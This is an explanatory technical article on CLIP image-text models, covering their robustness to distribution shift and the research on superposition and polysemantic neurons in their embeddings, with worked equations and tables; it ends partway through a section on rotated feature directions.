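# Superposition and polysemanticity in robust vision-language models

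## CLIP models, distribution shift and the vocabulary of features

Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training (CLIP) is a way of training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. OpenAI published the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained its models on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The name now covers all models trained this way, including open ones trained on public collections such as LAION-400M.

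CLIP models keep much of their accuracy when images change in style or source, which earlier image classifiers mostly did not. Researchers also find hundreds of human concepts, such as "striped" and "tennis court", in the models' internal vectors, often with several sharing the same neuron or direction. Superposition means representing more concepts in a space than it has dimensions, and a neuron or direction is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Whether these properties are connected to robustness depends a good deal on what "robust" means and where in the model one looks for a concept.

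### The two encoders and their loss

The image encoder $f_v$ turns an image into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the text encoder $f_t$ turns a text into a vector in the same $d$-dimensional space. That vector is the embedding of the image or text. Training proceeds in batches of $B$ images with their captions, so each batch contains $B^2$ possible pairings, of which $B$ are correct. For image $b$ and caption $c$, let

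$$s_{bc} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cos\left[f_v(x_v^{(b)}),\, f_t(x_t^{(c)})\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a positive number, the temperature, which training adjusts along with the weights. In the notation of Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, the symmetric contrastive loss is the average of an image half and a text half, which comes to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{bb}}}{\sum_{c} e^{s_{cb}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{bb}}}{\sum_{c} e^{s_{bc}}}\right]$$

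The first fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $b$ from all the images in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right caption for image $b$ from all the captions in the batch. The loss falls as both probabilities approach one, which happens when matching pairs have a higher cosine than mismatched ones. The temperature determines how much higher the cosine needs to be. If two candidates have cosines of 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.1 gives the better one a probability of 73%, and a temperature of 0.01 gives it more than 99.9%.

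The loss depends only on cosines between images and texts, so applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings does not change it. The loss therefore does not favor aligning a concept with a single coordinate of the embedding, although other parts of the training process might.

### From captions to a classifier

A trained CLIP model can classify images into categories for which it never had labelled examples ("zero-shot" classification). The user writes a short text for each of $K$ classes, for instance "an image of a lion", and passes it through the text encoder. Each text embedding, scaled to length one and divided by $\tau$, becomes one row of a matrix $W$ with $K$ rows and $d$ columns. For a new image $x$ the class scores are

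$$W\,\frac{f_v(x)}{\lVert f_v(x)\rVert}$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest score. $W$ is the classifier head. An ordinary supervised classifier has a head of the same shape, except that training on labels sets its rows, where here the class names do. This makes it possible to put the two kinds of model side by side and compare what their heads read from the image embeddings.

### Two meanings of robustness

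For years most image classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million images in its training set. Distribution shift is the difference between the images a model trained on and those it has to classify afterwards. Work on CLIP usually measures it with five test sets that keep ImageNet's classes, or some of them, and change the images:

- ImageNet-V2: new photographs, gathered by a close copy of the original procedure.
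- ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches, about 50 per class.
- ImageNet-R: art, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ObjectNet: real objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A: unmodified photographs from 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) got them wrong.

The sets are old for the field but still in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses four of the five as its natural-shift tests.

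All of these are natural shifts in the sense of Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, because nobody altered the pixels to provoke errors. In an adversarial perturbation, by contrast, an attacker computes a small change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model misclassify the image. The A in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but the dataset consists of ordinary photographs that somebody filtered. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. The exception was small changes between neighbouring video frames, where adversarially trained models held up better than their accuracy predicted, though on average they lost accuracy.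 This evidence predates CLIP and covers transfer only from synthetic to natural robustness, but it is reason enough not to treat a CLIP model's accuracy on sketches as a sign of protection against an attacker.

### Effective robustness

Accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness on its own, because better classifiers tend to do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted images, yet one would hardly call it the more robust of the two. Their remedy is to ask how far a model lies above the trend. They plot accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on the standard one for models trained on ImageNet without any special measures, fit a line $\beta$, and define effective robustness as

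$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)$$

The fit is straight only after a change of scale, the logit, $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. Crabbé and colleagues refitted the line to the accuracies that Taori's group had collected, averaging over the five shifted sets, and obtained

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.76\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 1.49$$

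OpenAI's ViT-B/16, a CLIP model whose image encoder is a mid-sized vision transformer, has a zero-shot accuracy of 68% on ImageNet. $\mathrm{logit}(0.68)$ is about 0.75, and $0.76 \times 0.75 - 1.49 \approx -0.92$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 29%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy should therefore get about 29% of the shifted images right. The CLIP model gets 60%, so its effective robustness is about 31 points.

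The table below applies the same arithmetic to other models in the pool of Crabbé and colleagues to show how the measure varies between them. The first two columns of figures are their measurements, and the last two are calculated from the fitted line.

| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 68% | 60% | 29% | 31 points |
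| The same model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81% | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| ViT-B/16, supervised on ImageNet only | 80% | 41% | 39% | 2 points |
| ResNet-50 CLIP, trained on ImageNet photographs and their titles | 25% | 9% | 9% | 0 points |

Fine-tuning (further training, here on ImageNet's labels) raises the score on ImageNet by 13 points, lowers it on the shifted sets by 5, and removes about half of the effective robustness. The model in the last row differs from CLIP only in its training images, and it has no effective robustness.

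CLIP's robustness also varies by visual factor, which a single average doesn't show. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on photographs annotated for ten visual factors. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the ImageNet models on six factors, including texture, colour and shape, and worse on two, unusual poses and partial views of the object.

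### Where the robustness comes from

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might explain the 31 points. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, language during training, language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

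To isolate the effect of language, they needed images with both captions and class labels, so they built ImageNet-Captions. A large part of ImageNet came from Flickr, and they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. The text contains the class name for 94% of these images. They then trained a CLIP model on the images with the captions and a plain classifier on the same images with the labels. On most of the shifts, both models fell on roughly the same line. Loading OpenAI's trained text encoder into the CLIP model raised its accuracy but added no effective robustness. These models are weak (31.5% on ImageNet with the fullest captions), but a stronger CLIP model, trained on all of ImageNet with template sentences as captions, reached 76.6% and still behaved like an ordinary classifier under distribution shift.

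The second experiment instead removed the language model from a setting where CLIP is robust. YFCC-15M is a set of nearly 15 million Flickr images with English text. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the images alone, using a method called SimCLR, and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was close to CLIP's. Language still played a part, because the labels came from the captions, but a text encoder was evidently not needed.

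The remaining explanations for CLIP's robustness were easier to rule out. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size by showing that training on a random fraction of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness. Over a hundred variations of the prompts gave no real gain, and contrastive methods applied to ImageNet alone gave little or none. That left the distribution of the training images, and Fang and colleagues concluded that its diversity is the main cause. The experiments firmly support the training distribution as the main cause, but "diversity" is more of an interpretation, since they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity by itself.

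A third meaning of "robustness" in this literature is robustness to class imbalance, where some classes are far more common than others in the training data. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), Wen, Zhao and colleagues also trained on ImageNet-Captions and found that more descriptive text makes CLIP more robust in this sense. This does not contradict the earlier result, because language can help with class imbalance without helping a model recognize sketches.

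### Generalisation or resemblance

If the training images are the cause, the "shifted" sets may simply be less shifted for CLIP than for a model trained on ImageNet. This concern has two versions, one about how robustness is measured and one about the images.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, questioned how effective robustness is measured. The measure takes ImageNet accuracy as its reference, which matches the training distribution of ImageNet models but not of CLIP models. When they used a test set drawn from YFCC as the reference, with ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set, the ImageNet models looked more robust than the YFCC-trained CLIP models. A model does relatively badly on a reference set from a distribution it wasn't trained on, so the fitted line predicts low shifted accuracy for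 it, and any accuracy above that prediction looks like robustness. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both references at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. The average advantage of their LAION-trained models shrank from 6.0 points to 0.0, and that of the YFCC-trained ones from 2.6 to 0.8. For larger LAION-trained models they downloaded, it fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

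OpenAI's ViT-B/16 still labels 60% of the shifted images correctly, compared with 41% for its supervised counterpart. The correction removes only the idea of a surplus beyond what performance on both kinds of training data would predict. It also requires a test set from each training distribution, and OpenAI never released its data, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the 31 points this way. It is safe to call a CLIP model robust as long as that means robust relative to ImageNet.

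Two studies by overlapping teams have examined the training images, with results that seem at first to disagree. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet image is, then retrained CLIP. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so copies and close lookalikes are not the main explanation for CLIP's generalization.

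But deleting lookalikes of particular sketches leaves many other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained a classifier to tell natural photographs from renditions and applied it to the earlier study's pruned data. At least 6.4% of those images were still renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. They then assembled 57 million natural images from LAION and trained CLIP on these alone. Its accuracy on renditions dropped markedly, and they concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains.

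That wording is a little strong for what they tested. Of the five standard sets, only ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R consist of renditions. The other three are photographs, for which the absence of drawings from the training data is not the issue. For the rendition sets, though, the evidence is strong that much of CLIP's apparent robustness is familiarity with the style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) is consistent with this finding. It used controlled training sets that varied which styles appeared with which classes, and found that models needed a diverse range of styles in training to handle a new one. Models also don't always recombine known styles and classes successfully, and may do worse on a class in a style they saw only with other classes than in a style they never saw.

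### Concepts, directions and singular vectors

Tracing robustness to the training data does not explain what those data changed inside the model. Crabbé and colleagues took up this question by examining the embeddings of robust and non-robust models. In their paper, as in much of the field, "feature" can mean a single coordinate of the embedding, an arbitrary line through the space, or the thing in the image that a model has learned to recognise. To keep these meanings apart, this section uses "concept" for a property of the input that a person can name and "direction" for a unit vector in the embedding space. A coordinate (a "neuron") is a direction along one axis. It is an empirical question which concepts one can read from which direction.

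There are infinitely many directions, so a study has to choose some. Crabbé and colleagues chose the ones that the classifier head uses, and found them by singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each term, the product $v_i^{\top}h$ measures how far the image embedding $h$ extends along the direction $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ scales this number, and the vector $u_i$ distributes the result over the $K$ classes, raising some scores and lowering others. For example, a term might raise the scores of all dog breeds and lower those of vehicles. The terms sum exactly to the class scores. The $v_i$, called the right singular vectors, are perpendicular to one another, and there are at most $\min(K, d)$ of them. Any part of an embedding that is perpendicular to all of them has no effect on the prediction.

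Singular vectors are a sensible choice for studying what a classifier depends on, but the algebra makes them perpendicular regardless of how the model represents concepts. If a model gives each concept its own direction and two of these directions overlap, no set of perpendicular vectors can line up with both, so at least one singular vector will carry a mixture. Such overlap is unavoidable when a space holds more concepts than it has dimensions.

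## How a space holds more concepts than it has dimensions

Suppose a network gives every concept its own direction and represents an image by adding up the directions of the concepts in it. For $n$ concepts, write $z_i$ for the strength of concept $i$ in the image (zero if it is absent) and $a_i$ for its direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. The network's vector is then

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i a_i = Az$$

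where the directions $a_i$ are the columns of the matrix $A$. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, define superposition as this equation together with $d < n$, so that $A$ has fewer rows than columns. Only the step from concepts to vector has to be linear. The path from pixels to $z$ runs through the whole encoder and can be as complicated as the encoder allows.

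A space can easily have more concept directions than dimensions, since even a plane has room for ten thousand directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a stricter definition of superposition. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder (any procedure that turns $y$ back into an estimate of $z$) must recover the value of each concept to a stated accuracy. The definition refers to directions rather than neurons because rotating a set of perpendicular directions can make each neuron respond to several concepts without creating any superposition.

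Both definitions take $A$ and $z$ as given. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses $z$ and can inspect $A$ after training. In a trained encoder, nobody can see either, and the entries of $z$ need not match concepts that people have names for.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions. To fit a third concept, place the three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

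$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The simplest way to read a concept is to take the dot product of $y$ with its direction, which gives

$$a_i \cdot y = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (a_i \cdot a_j)\, z_j$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from the other concepts. Here every overlap $a_i \cdot a_j$ is $\cos 120° = -\tfrac{1}{2}$.

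| Concepts in the image | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 at strength 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Concepts 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Concept 1 at strength 1, concept 2 at 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| All three at strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is active, replacing negative readings with zero gives exactly the right result, 1, 0, 0. The function that does this is called ReLU and is a standard component of neural networks. It works however strongly the concept is active.

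With two active concepts, the same procedure starts to fail. In the second row, it finds the correct pair but at half strength, so a stricter threshold, such as 0.6, would miss both. In the third row, it misses the weaker concept, as it does whenever that concept is less than half as strong as the other. In the last row, the three directions cancel, so $y$ is the same as for an image with none of the concepts, and no decoder can use $y$ to distinguish the two cases.

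### When training produces superposition

One can draw such an arrangement by hand, but that doesn't mean a network would learn it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this on very small networks with artificial concepts. Each $z_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses $z$ into $d$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild it with the same matrix, a bias $b$ and a ReLU:

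$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^{\top}A z + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2$$

The loss $L$, averaged over many random inputs, weights the error on each concept by its importance $I_i$. In a real classifier, an important concept would be one that many predictions depend on.

In one experiment, a network had to represent five concepts of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network kept only as many concepts as it had dimensions, whatever the sparsity.

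The difference comes from the price of overlap. For the linear version, Elhage and colleagues write the loss approximately as

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert a_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(a_j \cdot a_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more concepts, and the second rises with every overlap, positive or negative. Without a ReLU, adding concepts beyond the $d$-th never lowers the total. With a ReLU, negative overlaps add no error on inputs with a single active concept, because the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Small positive overlaps add little error. Neighbours in a regular pentagon overlap by about +0.31, and the trained networks remove this with a slightly negative bias and compensate with longer vectors $a_i$.

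The smallest case, two concepts in one dimension, shows why the change from dropping a concept to packing it is abrupt. Suppose that each concept is either present (1) or absent (0), independently and with probability $p$, and that the first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I \leq 1$. The network can drop the second concept and always answer zero for it, at an average cost of $Ip$. Or it can put the two in opposite directions, so that $y = z_1 - z_2$. A ReLU then reads both correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and both are lost. This costs $(1+I)p^2$. Packing is cheaper when

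$$p < \frac{I}{1+I}$$

When two concepts are equally important, packing both in is better than leaving the second out only if each is present in fewer than half of inputs. The survey by Shi and colleagues includes the same calculation. If the second concept is a tenth as important as the first, each must be present in fewer than one input in eleven. At the threshold, the best solution jumps directly from leaving the second concept out to giving it a full-length direction.

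Elhage and colleagues found the same jump in training. They varied sparsity and relative importance and trained ten networks for each combination. The extra concept was either absent, stored in superposition, or given its own dimension, with sharp boundaries between these regions. They call this a phase change. The survey by Shi and colleagues points to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the paper, that reports a further regime missing from this map. At low sparsity, the network mixes two important concepts into one direction even though they are uncorrelated.

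In larger toy models with equally important concepts, the arrangements fall into regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons. One can express how much room each concept gets as a fraction of a dimension,

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert a_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{a}_i \cdot a_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is $a_i$ scaled to length one. For the triangle above this gives $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, and three concepts with two thirds of a dimension each fill the plane exactly. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes are at least partly peculiar to their set-up, and later work bears this out. According to the survey, a toy model with a different loss produces one large block of overlapping directions instead of many small shapes. The more general result, that rare concepts make packing worthwhile, has a simpler basis and is more likely to carry over to real networks,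 but the toy experiments can't establish that it does.

### How small the overlaps can be

The triangle has overlaps of one half, which would be ruinous with many concepts. High-dimensional spaces are much roomier. A result known as the Welch bound gives the smallest value that the worst overlap among $n$ unit vectors could possibly have:

$$\max_{i \neq j}\, \lvert a_i \cdot a_j \rvert \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

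For three vectors in a plane, the Welch lower bound on the largest overlap between any two is exactly one half, so the triangle is optimal. The embedding of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has 512 dimensions. With 733 directions the bound is about 0.024, and with 8,192 it is about 0.043, which corresponds to an angle of 87.5 degrees. The bound less than doubles with eleven times as many directions, and it never exceeds $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$ however many are added.

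This is a lower bound, and a trained model may be far above it. Randomly chosen directions typically overlap by 0.044, but 8,192 of them form over 33 million pairs, and the worst pair will overlap by roughly 0.24. Even so, the number of directions that fit with all overlaps below a fixed limit grows exponentially with $d$, so room for directions is not the main constraint.

### Why the number of active concepts matters more

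An overlap of 0.04 is harmless when one concept is active. Trouble comes from adding up many such overlaps. Take random directions and $k$ other active concepts, each at strength 1. Every one of them contributes an overlap that is as likely to be negative as positive, with a mean square of $1/d$. The mean squares of independent contributions add, so the total interference has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

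In 512 dimensions with 20 other active concepts, this is about 0.2, compared with a signal of 1. The formula does not include the total number of concepts $n$, but a larger $n$ leads to more mistakes because each inactive concept is another chance for interference to pass as a signal. The table below gives the expected number of inactive concepts whose reading exceeds a threshold of 0.5, treating the interference as normally distributed.

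| Active concepts | Typical interference | False readings, 733 concepts | False readings, 8,192 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | fewer than 0.01 | fewer than 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4 | 47 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 37 | about 450 |

Increasing the number of concepts from 733 to 8,192 multiplies the errors by about eleven. Increasing the number of active concepts from 5 to 20 raises the errors from almost none to dozens. The scheme depends on sparsity, and some researchers include it in the definition of linear representation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalises linear representation as $f(x) = Az(x)$, where $z$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries for any input.

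It is hard to tell how sparse concepts are in real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) decomposed the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, using sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million learned directions. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). But training a sparse autoencoder penalises active units, so the low count is partly built in, and the reconstructions, which explained at least 65% of the variance, only had to be approximate. The result shows that a sparse description can capture much of the activity in a layer of a language model. It doesn't measure how many concepts the model itself has active, and it doesn't cover images.

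### What each kind of readout costs

The number of dimensions needed to hold $n$ concepts, with $k$ of them active at once, depends on the decoder used to read them. The survey by Shi and colleagues groups the known results by decoder, and the required number differs greatly between groups.

A space needs the most width when a single linear map must read every concept correctly for every possible combination of $k$ active concepts. Random signs don't help, because in some combinations all the interference has the same sign. Twenty overlaps of 0.043 then add up to 0.86, compared with a typical total of 0.2. Keeping the sum of $k$ overlaps of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ within an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $k/\sqrt{d} \leq \varepsilon$, or $d \geq k^2/\varepsilon^2$. This argument covers only one way to guarantee a good readout, but Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can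 a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that no choice of directions and linear map can do much better. The required width grows almost with the square of $k$, but only with the logarithm of $n$. Their lower bound holds for $k$ up to the order of $\log n$.

A decoder that exploits sparsity can work with a much smaller width. Among all the vectors $z$ that would produce the observed $y$, basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, finds the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. If $A$ roughly preserves the distances between sparse vectors, as suitable random matrices do, this recovers $z$ exactly from a width on the order of $k \log(n/k)$. For 20 active concepts out of 8,192, $k^2 \log n$ is about 3,600 and $k \log(n/k)$ is about 120. These figures leave out constants, so neither should be compared too closely with an actual width of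 512. Their scaling is more informative, because doubling $k$ quadruples the first and somewhat less than doubles the second. The drawback of basis pursuit is that it has to solve an optimisation problem for each image.

The thresholded dot product used in the triangle lies between these. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains that a yes-or-no answer is easier in one respect, because the interference only has to stay below the margin and the readings of all absent concepts don't have to be small. The paper also proves that a threshold recovers every sufficiently sparse combination when the directions are random and $d$ is large enough. At 512 dimensions, though, the theorem's formula gives no guarantee even for one active concept. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to a linear probe doesn't significantly raise the number of concepts a model can store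 if the probe has to work for every combination. A threshold helps mostly with typical combinations, like those in the table above.

In typical cases, a nonlinear decoder can recover sparse concepts much better than a linear one. When $n$ concepts in $d$ dimensions are uncorrelated and equally variable, even the best linear decoder explains on average at most $d/n$ of their variance, which is 6% for 8,192 concepts in 512 dimensions. Sparsity doesn't improve this figure, because a rare concept has so little variance that small errors on the many images without it are enough to outweigh it. Yet with 5 active concepts, a threshold on plain dot products makes almost no false detections. Similarly, for two concepts on a line, a linear decoder explains half the variance of each, however rare they are, while a ReLU explains 99% when each is present in one input in a hundred.

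This matters for CLIP because its classifier head and the projections used to look for concepts are both linear functions of the embedding. A concept that is hard to reconstruct linearly may still be present in the embedding and recoverable by other methods.

### Concepts that occur together

The calculations so far treat concepts as independent, but concepts in photographs are correlated. Tennis courts come with rackets, and fur comes with ears. Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated concepts in their toy models. Concepts that occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room and in nearby directions if there wasn't. When space was tighter still, they merged into one direction. Concepts that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. In that account, interference between concepts is mostly harmful, and the network reduces it through the angles it learns.

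Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this account is incomplete for realistic data. They kept the same kind of small network but replaced the artificial concepts with words. Each input records which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. The "true" concepts are therefore known, and they are correlated as words are in real text.

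In these networks, overlap between directions often helps reconstruction. The direction for "December" overlaps positively with the one for "Christmas", so when both words are in a passage, "December" strengthens the signal for "Christmas". "Beatles" is the clearest example. The network can hardly reconstruct the word when it is the only one in the input, but explains more than half of its variance in real passages. The surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles". When similar passages don't contain it, the ReLU and a negative bias suppress most of the false signal.

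The effect is strongest when the network has few dimensions or when training penalises large weights. Keeping every concept separate and filtering out the interference requires a direction of about unit length for each concept, so the total squared length is about $n$. Projecting all the concepts onto the $d$ dimensions in which they vary most requires a total of only $d$, and loses little information when the data are correlated. A network can use both strategies. In one with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could read 522 words, the most frequent ones, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

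However, the overlaps reflect correlations in the training data, and Prieto and colleagues note that interference will line up less well with the signal under distribution shift, when inputs have different correlations. A CLIP model that relied on such overlaps might therefore lose some of their benefit on unfamiliar images. This is a conjecture, since the experiments involve small autoencoders and text.

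If correlation can turn overlap from a cost into a help, then angles alone are not enough to measure interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure they call effective interference:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often the two concepts are active together, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when both are active. Suppose one pair of concepts overlaps by 0.5 and is active together in one image in a thousand, while another pair overlaps by 0.05 and is active together in one image in ten. If $M_{ij}$ is the same for both pairs, the second has ten times the effective interference of the first.

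Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and tracked both quantities. Over training, the squared overlaps between all the learned directions rose, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. Directions in use at the same time became more nearly perpendicular, an improvement that someone looking only at the angles between all the directions would have mistaken for worsening interference.

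A positive $I_{ij}$ means that two components reinforce each other in the reconstructed vector, and a negative one means that they partly cancel. Costa and Tolooshams state that neither sign shows whether the effect is good or bad for the model. The measure describes the directions that an autoencoder has learned, which may differ from the ones the network uses. Costa and Tolooshams found similar patterns when they fed the autoencoder raw pixels from images of handwritten digits, but they did not test a vision encoder.

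### Evidence from trained vision encoders

Liu and colleagues offer an indirect test for actual vision encoders, based on the observation that two networks can represent exactly the same concepts with different matrices $A$. Common measures of similarity between networks compare the vectors $y$, which depend on $A$ as well as on the concepts. For two independent random matrices and uncorrelated concepts, the expected similarity is only about $d/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$, even though both networks represent identical information. Recovering $z$ before comparing the networks should restore the similarity, and it did so in simulations.

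Liu and colleagues then compared pairs of vision encoders, including CLIP models and DINO models (which are trained on images without text), on ImageNet photographs. For each pair, they trained sparse autoencoders with one sparse code shared by both encoders. In most pairs and layers, one encoder's sparse code predicted the other encoder's activations better than the first encoder's raw activations did. Liu and colleagues describe this result as consistent with superposition.

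The result is also consistent with other explanations. The training objective included reconstructing each encoder's activations from the other's code, so the code was fitted to the same task it was scored on. The code also had twice as many entries as the activations and was produced by a nonlinear step. Such a code could well beat a linear prediction from raw activations even without superposition. The activations also came from layers inside the encoders, before the final embedding that CLIP's classifier head uses.

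## Why one direction comes to respond to several concepts

Researchers first suspected superposition because they kept finding neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one, so a polysemantic neuron can be a sign of superposition. It can also have other causes, some of which operate even when the layer has enough neurons for every concept.

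### From cats and cars to Spider-Man

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed eyes with whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which rules out one subtle shared pattern, such as the slight resemblance between cat eyes and headlights. Neurons like this make a network hard to trace, because a single weight connecting two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations between concepts.

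Olah and colleagues also observed this mixing between two layers of InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. The example shows that the network separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, but not that the next layer was short of neurons.

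A year later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined CLIP models whose image encoders are ResNets, mainly one called RN50-x4. One neuron in its last convolutional layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". They called neurons like this, which respond to one concept in several forms, multimodal. A photograph and a printed word have even less in common as pixels than a cat and a car, but these images share a subject, so responding to all of them doesn't by itself make the neuron polysemantic. Templeton and colleagues later found directions in Claude 3 Sonnet that also respond to the same concept in text and in images.

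The boundary between one concept and several isn't always sharp. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand across the range of activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At weaker activations, the neuron also responded to people he had worked with, such as Mike Pence. Researchers have to decide how loose an association can be before it counts as a second concept. A neuron can also be both multimodal and polysemantic. For example, one responds to waste containers and the word "trash", but also to necklaces.

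In a note, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* roughly classifies a sample of 50 neurons from this layer as 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. The 18% is only nine neurons, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. Some of the polysemantic neurons responded to concepts that were suspiciously linked. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called these neurons "conjoined" and did not rule out coincidence.

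### Rotation

The simplest way to get polysemantic neurons needs only two concepts and two dimensions. Give the concepts perpendicular directions, but turn both 45 degrees away from the axes:

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

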